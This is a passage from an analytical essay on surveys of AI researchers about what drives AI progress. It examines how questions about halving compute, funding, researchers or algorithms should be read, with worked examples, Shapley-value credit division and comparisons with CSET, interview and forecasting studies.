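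The calculation assumes that the industry researchers who replied resembled those who did not. That could be wrong if, for example, the people running the largest training runs were the least likely to have time for a survey. On the long-run effects of advanced AI, at least, the median answers from industry and academia differed by no more than 5 points.

### AI Impacts' replies to its critics

Critics have focused on the response rate. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that a 15% response rate cannot rule out serious bias and pointed out that some medical journals ask for at least 60%. The commenter suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100 each. A member of the survey team replied that they had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people responded. Even so, Grace names paying some respondents much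 more than $50 as one way to measure the remaining bias.

The *FAQ* defends the 15% response rate by comparing it with those of other surveys. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results implied only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers that recruited people in a similar way had a response rate of 4%.

She also argues that researchers had little chance to choose whether to take part based on their opinions. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and nearly all the others reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

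Most of these replies are about the risk of human extinction, where critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part. Grace's best evidence is that the median estimate of the risk was still 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. The suspicion is less plausible for the questions on causes, because an opinion about chip prices seems unlikely to affect whether someone opens a survey on the future of AI.

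Another commenter on the forum noted that non-response distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts the answers themselves. If respondents exaggerated the importance of every input by the same amount, the order of the five inputs would not change. The example answers are more likely to distort the ranking because they differed from one question to the next.

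## What does halving an input measure?

The five percentages would not be comparable even if every respondent had understood the questions and ignored the example answers, because AI Impacts asked about different kinds of cut. Respondents imagined half as many researchers and half as much money, but a slower fall in the price of computing and half as much progress in algorithms. The right answers also depend on the unit of progress, which AI Impacts did not specify. In a simple model of one decade, the slower fall in prices reduces AI progress by 8% in one reasonable unit and by 75% in another.

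### Half the amount or half the growth

The questions on researchers and funding halve an amount. In every year of the decade, the field has half the people, or half the money, that it really had. The question on datasets similarly halves the effort that went into them.

In the computing question, the price of computing starts at its real level but falls only 54% as far as it really did on a logarithmic scale. If prices fall steadily in both cases, computing costs twice as much as it really did by the middle of the period and four times as much by the end. Halving the funding, by contrast, makes a twofold difference throughout the period.

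Algorithmic progress is a result that depends on researchers, funding and compute, so the question about halving it overlaps with three of the others. A respondent who believes that half as many researchers would have made half as much algorithmic progress, and that researchers contribute in no other way, should give the same answer to the researchers and algorithms questions.

The difference between halving an amount and halving its growth matters most for inputs that grew a lot. If spending on compute doubles every year for ten years, it rises about 1,000-fold. Halving the amount leaves the field one doubling short at the end, or about a year behind. Halving the growth, as AI Impacts roughly did for prices, would leave it five doublings short. If the funding question had taken the same form as the computing question, the cut would have been far more severe, and funding might have ranked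 much higher.

### A worked example

Let progress be the growth in the natural logarithm (ln) of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that over ten years the price of computing falls 20-fold, spending on compute rises 1,000-fold and algorithms become 1,000 times as efficient. These are illustrative round numbers, not estimates. Total progress is then

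ln 20 + ln 1,000 + ln 1,000 = 3.0 + 6.9 + 6.9 = 16.8

We can change one input at a time and hold the others fixed. If prices fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, the same budget buys a quarter as much compute at the end of the decade. The loss is ln 4, or 1.4, which is 8% of 16.8.

Half the algorithmic progress means half of 6.9, a loss of 21%. Efficiency then rises about 32-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

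Halving the compute budget reduces progress by ln 2, or about 0.7, which is 4% of the total. This figure counts progress from the field's actual starting point. If the starting budget had also been half as large, spending would still have grown 1,000-fold, and someone who considers only growth could reasonably answer 0%.

Researchers affect progress through algorithms in this model, so the loss depends on how the pace of discovery responds to their number. The equation that GATE uses for software efficiency, S, covers three possibilities if I now stands for the number of researchers:

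growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

If φ is 0 and λ is 1, algorithmic progress is proportional to the number of researchers. Halving that number halves algorithmic progress, and the loss is again 21%.

If φ is 0 and λ is 0.5, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. Half as many researchers then make 71% as much algorithmic progress. The field loses 29% of the 6.9 from algorithms, which is 12% of the total.

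If φ and λ are both 1, ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. Efficiency rises in proportion to all the research done so far, so half the research produces a 500-fold improvement instead of a 1,000-fold one. The field loses one doubling, or 4% of total progress. The loss stays at one doubling however long the period lasts, while in the other two cases the gap widens every year.

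A respondent could therefore give a low answer for researcher effort, such as the 2022 median of 25%, and still think researchers are indispensable. They may think that researchers duplicate a lot of each other's work, or that a smaller field would have reached the same point a little later.

### How the unit changes the answer

AI Impacts left respondents to decide what progress meant. Some people measure it in orders of magnitude, as the calculation above does. Others may measure it by effective compute itself, which grows 20 million-fold in the example. By that measure, a field that ends up with a quarter of the effective compute has lost 75% of its progress.

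| Change to one input, others fixed | Loss in the logarithm of effective compute | Loss in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Prices fall 5-fold, not 20-fold | 8% | 75% |
| Half the algorithmic progress | 21% | 97% |
| Half the funding for compute | 4% | 50% |
| Half the researchers, progress proportional to their number | 21% | 97% |
| Half the researchers, progress goes with the square root | 12% | 87% |
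| Half the researchers, ideas get harder to find | 4% | 50% |

The 75% for prices is also the higher example answer in the survey's computing question. A respondent who thinks in logarithms could easily write 46 instead, because 46% of the logarithmic fall in prices is lost. But 46% is the cut to the input, which would equal the loss of progress only if cheaper computing had been the sole source of progress. In the example, cheaper computing accounts for 18% of total progress, so the loss is 46% of 18%, which is the 8% in the table.

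Another natural unit is the error a model makes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a scaling law for the error L of a language model in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. E is the error that no amount of scaling removes. Each further multiplication of N and D removes less error than the last, so scaling early in a decade reduces error more than the same scaling late in the decade. If, again for illustration, the removable error falls with the 0.05 power of effective compute, the smaller fall in prices would reduce the decade's improvement by 5%, and halving algorithmic progress would reduce it by 14%.

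The unit changes the size of the losses but not their order, as long as progress depends only on effective compute and always rises with it. The cut that removes the most effective compute then causes the largest loss in every unit. In the example, halving algorithmic progress removes more effective compute than the smaller fall in prices does. Computing would rank above algorithms only if algorithmic efficiency had risen less than 16-fold over the decade, because halving a 16-fold rise on a log scale reduces effective compute by a factor of 4, the same reduction as from the price change.

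Computing ranked first in the 2022 medians. Respondents may have believed that algorithms improved much less than 1,000-fold, or they may have had a smaller cut in mind. If "half as much progress" means that algorithms became 500 times as efficient instead of 1,000 times, the loss is 4% instead of 21%, and computing ranks first.

AI Impacts suggested imagining that conceptual insights arrived half as often, which fits the larger cut if every insight multiplies efficiency by a similar amount. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements to language models and found that a handful produced most of the gains, while many contributed little. The effect of halving the rate of insights would therefore depend heavily on whether the field missed one of the few big ones or only some of the small ones.

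### Sensitivity and contribution share

The questionnaire describes these questions as being about the "sensitivity" of progress to its inputs, which is how much progress would change if one input changed. People often want to know an input's contribution share instead. That is the fraction of total progress credited to the input when the credit is divided among all of them.

In the worked example, spending and algorithms each supply 6.9 of the 16.8 units of progress (41%), and cheaper computing supplies the other 18%. Yet halving funding reduces total progress by 4%, while halving algorithmic progress reduces it by 21%. The losses differ fivefold only because the first cut halves the level of spending, while the second halves the improvement in algorithms.

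Grace and colleagues infer contribution from sensitivity when they conclude that respondents saw all five inputs as having contributed substantially. They do so again when they say that the similar answers across inputs count against cheap computing as the dominant driver. A respondent who knew the example's figures and thought in logarithms would answer 8% for computing and 4% for funding. Both answers are small, even though physical compute supplied 59% of the progress in the example.

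Shares can also mislead, because only factors that changed get credit. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes two farmers who observe their chickens correctly but reach different conclusions about what causes yellow legs. The legs turn yellow only in chickens that have certain genes and eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees one of them develop yellow legs, and concludes that the trait is genetic. The other keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from diet.

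AI researchers may disagree for the same reason, if those at companies mostly see compute vary and academics with a fixed set of chips mostly see methods vary.

### Why the answers can add up to more than 100%

The 2022 medians added up to 220%, and even 100% would have been a high total for questions about halving an input. If progress were the sum of five separate contributions, each proportional to its input, halving each input in turn would remove half of its contribution, and the five losses would add up to 50%.

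Larger totals arise when inputs depend on one another. Epidemiologists meet this problem when a disease has several causes. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year:

| | Does not drink | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12. Without smoking it would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. Without drinking it would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The two figures add up to 142% because cases that need both causes are counted twice. On the simplest reading, 1 of the 12 cases would have happened anyway, 3 need only smoking, 2 need only alcohol and 6 need both.

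With more causes, the total has no upper limit. Rothman and Greenland use this to rebut a 1970s argument against government scientists' estimate that up to 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics of the estimate argued that smoking, diet and alcohol accounted for too much cancer for it to be right, but a high percentage for those causes does not limit the percentage for work. For the same reason, a high answer for computing does not imply a low one for algorithms.

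The same thing happens inside AI models, even on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues changed components of a small language model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Multiplying the separate effects gives a predicted 21.7-fold compute saving from all the improvements together, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. In logarithms, the separate effects add up to 149% of the combined effect.

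When inputs can replace each other, the effects of removing each one alone add up to less than the inputs achieved together. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently. Without one of them, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so their separate effects add up to 0%, although removing both would have meant no calculus.

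A total of 220% suggests that respondents saw the inputs as complementary, or that they counted the same loss under several headings, such as funding, researchers and algorithms. As a rough check, we can treat the five inputs as separate multipliers and use the 2022 medians. Halving all five at once would then leave 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.65 × 0.75, or about 5% of the decade's progress. That is possible if by progress respondents meant something like effective compute. If they meant steps towards human-level ability, 5% seems far too low for a field half the size, and double counting is the better explanation.

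Some respondents may also have written 50 whenever they were unsure, which would bring their total to 250% even if they had no view on how the inputs interact.

### Dividing the credit

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) argues that when causes interact, nobody can say how much of a single result each one produced. He first published the argument in 1974. If two people lay bricks, he would credit each with the bricks they laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he thinks it absurd to compare their contributions by volume.

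Game theorists still have a rule for dividing the total. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, puts the participants in a random order and credits each with what they add when they join those before them. The average of this credit over all possible orders is now called the Shapley value. The values always add up to the total, and interchangeable participants receive the same amount.

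The laboratory's budget rose from $1 million to $10 million while the price of computing fell to a quarter of its earlier level, so the laboratory's compute rose from 1 million units to 40 million, a gain of 39 million.

| Order of the changes | Credit to cheaper computing (millions of units) | Credit to the larger budget (millions of units) |
|---|---|---|
| Price falls, then budget rises | 3 | 36 |
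| Budget rises, then price falls | 30 | 9 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16.5 | 22.5 |

Cheaper computing gets 42% of the credit and the larger budget gets 58%. If we instead remove each change from the finished result, as a survey respondent might, their shares are 77% and 92%, which add up to 169%.

Analysts use Shapley values to divide credit for AI progress among its inputs. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied them to image classification, averaging each input's contribution over the six orders in which algorithms, compute and data can be changed. Their model is not linear, so each input's share would otherwise depend on which one they changed first. They repeated the calculation with accuracy converted to log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For the improvement from AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, to the later BiT-L,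 this changed the share for algorithms only from 40.8% to 39.9%.

A bigger change of unit can matter much more. In the ten-year example, the Shapley shares on a logarithmic scale are 18% for prices, 41% for spending and 41% for algorithms. Measured in effective compute itself, they are 32%, 34% and 34%. These shares are nearly equal because whichever of the three changes last adds almost all of the 20 million-fold increase, and the Shapley method averages over all orders.

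Shapley values also depend on how finely the analyst divides the inputs. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 3 million people and a charity whose reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the state counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 for the same work if the state counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. Counting researchers, funding and algorithms as separate inputs to AI progress, instead of algorithms alone, would change the shares in the same way.

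Another of Shapley's examples has a landowner with a field and many labourers without land. If the harvest grows with the square root of the number of labourers, losing half of them reduces it by 29%, and losing all of them reduces it by 100%. The labourers' Shapley share is 33% of the harvest. If each earned what the last labourer adds, as in a competitive market, together they would receive 50%. With compute as the field and researchers as the labourers, these four percentages are different measures of how much researchers matter, and the halving question is about the first, 29%.

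### What else would have changed?

So far, each calculation has changed one input and held the others fixed. In reality, companies and researchers would have reacted to the change. AI Impacts did not tell respondents whether to account for these reactions, so they had to decide for themselves.

In the funding question, a laboratory with half the money would have to cut staff, chips or both. Halving both would raise the loss in the worked example from 4% to between 8% and 25%, depending on how algorithmic progress responds to the number of researchers. Funding should then matter more than researcher effort, and its median was 10 points higher in both 2016 and 2022.

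For computing, the main uncertainty is whether companies would have made up for dearer chips by spending more. Suppose the amount of compute they buy varies with the price raised to the power −ε. With chips at four times the real price, the outcomes in the example are:

| ε | Compute bought | Spending | Loss of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 4 times as much | 0% |
| 0.5 | Half | Twice as much | 4% |
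| 1 | A quarter | Unchanged | 8% |
| 1.5 | An eighth | Half | 12% |

The Jevons paradox implies that ε is above 1. More expensive computing would then have led companies to spend less on it in total, and the loss would be larger than the 8% figure for a fixed budget.

Large budgets are harder to multiply than small ones. A laboratory that spent $1 million on chips could perhaps have found $4 million, but a company that spent $10 billion would have had great difficulty finding $40 billion. The price gap in the survey question is small in the early years, when budgets were small, and reaches its full size when budgets are hardest to increase. This too suggests that higher spending would have made up only part of the difference.

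More expensive chips would also have affected algorithmic progress. Researchers would have had more reason to look for efficient methods, but less compute for the experiments needed to find them. It is not obvious which effect would have been stronger.

Some methods also work better at larger scale, so a field with less compute would have gained less from the same discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

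Suppose, as an extreme case, that the worked example's entire 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency depended on growth in compute, with each doubling of compute raising efficiency by the same factor. Physical compute grows 20,000-fold, so losing a factor of 4 removes 14% of all progress (ln 4 / ln 20,000) instead of 8%. If spending also halves, as it does when ε is 1.5, the loss reaches 21%, the same as from halving algorithmic progress directly. A researcher who ranks computing equal to or above algorithms may be counting these knock-on effects, while one who ranks it lower may be holding everything else fixed.

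Past data are of limited help in deciding who is right. Ho and colleagues warn that better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together, so it is hard to separate their effects. Respondents faced the same difficulty, because none had worked through a decade in which algorithms advanced quickly while computing stayed expensive.

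## What have researchers said when asked in other ways?

Other surveys and interviews have asked AI researchers what limits their own projects, what they would buy with more money, and what would happen if compute or labour became abundant. The answers seem to contradict each other. In the largest of these surveys, respondents said skilled people mattered most to their own work but credited compute with more of the field's progress than any other input. Both can be right, because an input can drive growth for years and then stop being the scarce one.

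### What limits researchers' own projects

In June and July 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States. It published the results in *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023). *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method more fully. CSET listed about 27,000 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and nearly 3,900 people in technical AI jobs. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. If it invited everyone on the list, fewer than 2% replied, compared with 17% in the AI Impacts survey of the same summer. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

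Respondents first considered the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. The 90% is weak evidence that people are the scarce input, since probably every successful research project needs some skill.

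In a second question, researchers had to choose what they would spend money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Hiring researchers, programmers or engineers was the choice of 52%. About a fifth chose more or better compute, and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data. However, many academics use machines that their university has already paid for, so they would tend to spend extra money on staff even if their research depends heavily on computing.

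Gelles and colleagues also asked researchers how often shortages had changed their plans over the past two years. Researchers rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. They also revised projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, but about as often for lack of people as for lack of compute.

Compute shortages were still common. Some 76% of respondents had revised projects at least "sometimes" for lack of compute, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason. This is probably because researchers short of chips can train a smaller model, whereas a project without data or people cannot start. Counting rejected projects therefore understates how much compute shapes research. Some researchers also avoid the problem in advance. One respondent wanted more compute but was "choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by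 these things".

CSET collected another 47 responses through its networks but left them out of the main analysis. Including them does not change the core results, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the collection of materials behind the study.

### Academia and industry, heavy and light users

Academics reported spending much less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but running graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, for about the same number of hours. Gelles and colleagues prefer to measure compute in hours because more people could report them and universities often get discounts or own their machines. But the number of operations is what matters for training a model, and an old chip performs far fewer in an hour than a new one, so academics may have used much less compute by that measure.

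Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried that a shortage would limit their contributions over the next decade. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarised the study, 35% of academics saw better computing resources as a significant reason to move to the private sector, half the share who named better pay.

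Respondents' answers differed more by how much compute they used than by who employed them. Heavy users worried more about future access, more often changed their plans because they lacked compute, and more often made compute their top budget priority. Academics at the upper end of compute use were the most worried. Heavy users were also more likely to say that compute had driven AI progress over the past decade and would do so over the next.

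So researchers' views of the whole field vary with their own working conditions. Heavy users of compute may know more about what scale can do. People who already believed in scale may have chosen compute-intensive work, which is close to what Gelles and colleagues suggest explains the differences in concern. Or researchers may generalise from their own projects. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, but any of them would make a survey's ranking depend on how many heavy users it reached.

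The 2022 sample probably contained few people from the companies that train the largest models. Only 120 of those who finished the survey worked in industry. Of these, 84 were at companies with more than 500 employees, and many companies of that size don't train such models. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that compute constrains work on large general-purpose models, but think this affects a small minority of researchers. But that minority may account for much of the progress people have in mind when they answer questions about the field.

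### What drove the field

The CSET survey also included a question similar to the one AI Impacts asked. Respondents said how strongly they agreed that AI progress over the past decade was the result of each of five factors, then did the same for the next decade. The table shows the share who strongly agreed.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
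| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Gilbert + Tobin describes the first figure as the share who thought compute was the primary driver. But respondents rated each of the five factors separately and could strongly agree about all of them, so the past-decade figures add up to 202%.

Compute ranked first in CSET's survey, as the cost of computing did in the AI Impacts survey, which ran over almost the same weeks. CSET's result is useful support for the AI Impacts finding because its question gave no example percentages that could have raised the answer for compute, and didn't ask about a different size of cut for each input. Compute's 12-point lead over data is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of more than 400. The next three factors are only two points apart, so their order isn't meaningful.

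The agreement is only partial, because CSET asked about "more compute", which includes the growth in spending, while AI Impacts asked only about the fall in the price of computing.

The survey results also differ on algorithms, which were in the lowest-rated group in CSET's survey but tied for second in AI Impacts' 2022 medians. CSET's respondents gave that low rating before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those releases are a less convincing explanation for why algorithms fell in AI Impacts' 2023 ranking. The CSET result fits better with the idea that the mix of respondents mattered, because both CSET in 2022 and AI Impacts in 2023 drew respondents from a wider range of publications than the two machine learning conferences used in AI Impacts' earlier rounds. However, the surveys' questions differ too much to settle this.

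The number of researchers ranked low as a factor in both surveys, even though CSET's respondents valued talent highly in their own projects. These results are compatible, because a project can depend on one person's rare skill even if adding a thousand people of ordinary ability to the field makes little difference. AI Impacts asked about the number of researchers and told respondents to hold researcher quality fixed.

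For the next decade, respondents expected algorithms to become the leading driver and compute to fall by 19 points. CSET warns (in a passage quoted by Gilbert + Tobin) that this could reflect researchers' own interests, since they tend to find progress through scale less interesting than progress through new ideas. The same bias could have led them to give compute less credit for past progress, though they still ranked it first.

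The first four years of that decade have not gone as they expected. In November 2026, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which convenes an expert panel every five years, concluded that increasing compute and data had driven the main advances in generative AI since 2021. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel also found this approach was running into shortages of both. The panel saw the frontier moving towards models that use more compute to reason about each question, which changes how compute is used more than it reduces the reliance on it.

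Researchers have continued to doubt that scale will be enough. In a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that adding compute and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. They could still believe that compute produced most of the progress so far, because the question was about whether one method can reach a distant goal.

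### Why the present limit and the past driver can differ

Suppose each researcher in a laboratory can keep up to ten chips busy. The laboratory starts with 10 researchers and 10 chips, so it can use all 10 chips for experiments. A decade later it has 20 researchers and 1,000 chips. The staff can use only 200 of the chips, so the volume of experiments has grown 20-fold.

There would have been no growth without the extra chips, but there would still have been 10-fold growth without the extra staff. Chips were clearly the more important driver over the decade, but adding more now would have no effect. A director asked what limits the laboratory today would say people, and would spend any new money on hiring.

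The example is extreme because researchers and chips cannot replace each other at all beyond the ten-to-one ratio. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that whether an input holds back output depends on how strongly it complements the others. Where people can substitute for chips, for instance by designing smaller experiments, a shortage of chips limits output less.

"I would hire" is also a poor guide to what more money would do for AI as a whole, even though it is a sensible answer about a single project. A professor with twice the budget can hire a talented researcher away from another university. This speeds up the professor's project but slows down the other one, so the field may gain little. If every laboratory tried this, salaries would rise long before the number of skilled researchers did.

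AI Impacts' question about researchers falls between the two. Respondents considered the whole field over a whole decade, but they imagined removing people who were actually there, so they had to judge how scarce those people were at the time. A researcher thinking of an early year, when everyone in the field lacked chips, might reasonably say that half the people could have done most of the work, while one thinking of the end of the decade might not.

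### Two earlier polls

Before compute became the usual explanation for AI progress, experts saw promise in a wide range of approaches. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a poll from 2012 and 2013 that drew 170 responses from 549 invitations. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options.

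Respondents chose cognitive science most often (47.9%), followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience (42.0% each) and artificial neural networks (39.6%). Faster computing hardware came fifth (37.3%), just ahead of large datasets (35.5%). Another option, methods that were still completely unknown, drew 32.5%, and 17.8% thought that no method would ever work.

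The poll does not show that AI researchers in general overlooked the neural networks, hardware and datasets in the middle of this list, which are roughly the combination that later dominated the field. About two-thirds of the responses came from participants in conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, one on the philosophy of AI and the others on artificial general intelligence. Only 29 came from the group of 100 highly cited AI authors. With 170 answers, the 10-point gap between cognitive science and hardware could also be partly due to chance. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance", since they had asked the question mainly to get people thinking before making a forecast.

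The poll was also about the future, so it neither supports nor contradicts AI Impacts' ranking of what drove past progress. Like CSET's respondents, the poll's respondents expected ideas to matter more than hardware in the years ahead.

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses, which they reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They asked how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computational resources. Just over half of the participants (51.2%) expected the rate of progress to at least double.

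Gruetzemacher and colleagues stress the general agreement that more compute would help. But the other half expected unlimited compute to less than double the speed of research, so they must have thought that something else would soon become the limit, perhaps ideas, data or researchers' time. The survey didn't ask about unlimited talent or data, so its results can't show which input matters most. The page with the compute question also showed a chart of training compute doubling every 3.5 months, which may have encouraged people to think of compute as the main driver of progress.

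### What people in the laboratories say

Since 2024, interviewers have asked people from leading AI companies mostly about what would happen if AI took over AI research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of these companies. They imagined that their employer had replaced each worker with 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

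Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would become the main constraint. They estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. The most cautious expected ten years of progress in four or five years, and the most optimistic expected 60 years' worth in three.

These estimates imply how much researcher effort affects the speed of progress. If speed varies with labour raised to the power k, a 2-fold increase in speed from 900 times the labour gives a k of 0.10, and a 20-fold increase gives 0.44. Halving the labour would then slow progress by 7% in the first case and 26% in the second. The higher figure is close to AI Impacts' 2022 median of 25% for researcher effort.

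The match is encouraging but fragile. With 900 times the labour, compute becomes so scarce that further labour adds little, which lowers k. Halving the real number of researchers would probably slow progress more than this calculation suggests. The sample is also very small, and Forethought found its interviewees through existing contacts. It thinks they best represent researchers who expect rapid progress.

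Their comments on current work are more direct evidence about bottlenecks. One said that compute already limited experiments because there was a backlog waiting to run. Others described work limited by people. Small experiments mostly take as long as the code takes to write, and one researcher thought fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model for a particular purpose, was limited more by talent than by compute. Even within one company, whether compute or people are the bottleneck therefore depends on the size of the experiment.

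For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed a larger group of 25 in August and September 2025. The group included seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. One frontier researcher called human time "a very key constraint on progress" at present, but expected the constraint to disappear once models could evaluate their own answers.

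Field and colleagues asked what might stand in the way of automating AI research. That scenario assumes human labour is no longer scarce, so attention naturally turns to the other inputs. They also counted what people happened to mention in conversation, and did not ask everyone to choose between inputs. The count of 11 for compute and one for people should therefore not be read as a ranking of the two.

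The interviews help to show which kind of labour matters. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. In earlier interviews for Epoch AI, reported in *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) also found that participants thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. If good judgement about which experiments to run is the scarce part, a laboratory could double its programming staff and barely speed up, while losing a few exceptional people could hurt it badly. A survey question about the number of researchers cannot distinguish between these kinds of labour.

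Forecasters draw a similar distinction between compute and methods. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with AI or forecasting experience and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, estimated the chance of a sharp acceleration before 2029, defined as a two-year period in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

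Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much. They thought improvements made after the main phase of training were the most likely to speed up. These answers are weak evidence about what drove past progress, because physical compute has little room to accelerate however much it has contributed. It has grown so fast that keeping up the pace may require unsustainable investment.

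In April 2026, Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the chip shortage was affecting even the research teams at NVIDIA, which designs the chips. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that nobody has publicly established how much compute limits frontier research, and that studies of automated research have reached conflicting conclusions. The best evidence would be AI companies' internal records of how long experiments wait for chips and how long chips sit idle for lack of experiments.

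### How laboratories explain their own progress

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They must think research labour matters enough for a huge increase in it to be dangerous. They could still give a low answer to AI Impacts' question about halving the number of researchers, because even a weak effect becomes large when labour grows several hundredfold.

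In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

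The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave AI itself much more of the credit. He said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true, because the company was describing the rate of progress in October and Kavukcuoglu was describing its causes in November. If each improvement takes more research than the last, a laboratory needs more and more labour just to maintain its pace. AI could provide that extra labour, and so be a major factor in every new model, even if progress gets no faster.

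The two accounts conflict if Kavukcuoglu was counting Argon's above-trend score among the recent gains. The October explanation for that score was compute and organisational investment, with no mention of help from AI. The accounts would then agree only if "organisational investment" included the company's AI tools for its own researchers.

The October account is better evidence about speed than the other one, because Google DeepMind backed it with an index of capabilities and a count of code changes. It also fits better with AI Impacts' ranking, since it lists compute among the causes of the one departure from the trend. But the company chose which measurements to publish, and it has reasons to play down self-improvement when discussing safety and to exaggerate it when promoting its models.

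## How much did compute and algorithms contribute when measured?

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for roughly a quarter of that growth and bigger budgets for the rest. Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Estimates of how fast it reduces the compute needed for a given performance range from about 1.6-fold to 10-fold a year, so algorithms may have supplied between a fifth and three-fifths of the growth in effective compute. On every one of these estimates, cheaper computing contributed less than either bigger budgets or better algorithms, although it was the input for which respondents to AI Impacts' surveys gave the highest answers.

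### How to measure algorithmic progress

Researchers infer algorithmic progress from how much compute different models needed. In one method, they pick a performance score, find the model that reached it with the least training compute in each year, and track how fast that minimum falls. If the score took 1,000 units of compute in 2018 and 125 in 2021, the requirement halved every year on average.

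This method needs few assumptions, but it leaves few models to work with, because most have scores too far from the chosen one or no published compute figure. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gives an extreme case in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year.

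The alternative is to fit a scaling law with a time term. Ho and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of language models, treating a model's size N and training data D as worth more the later its release. In simplified form:

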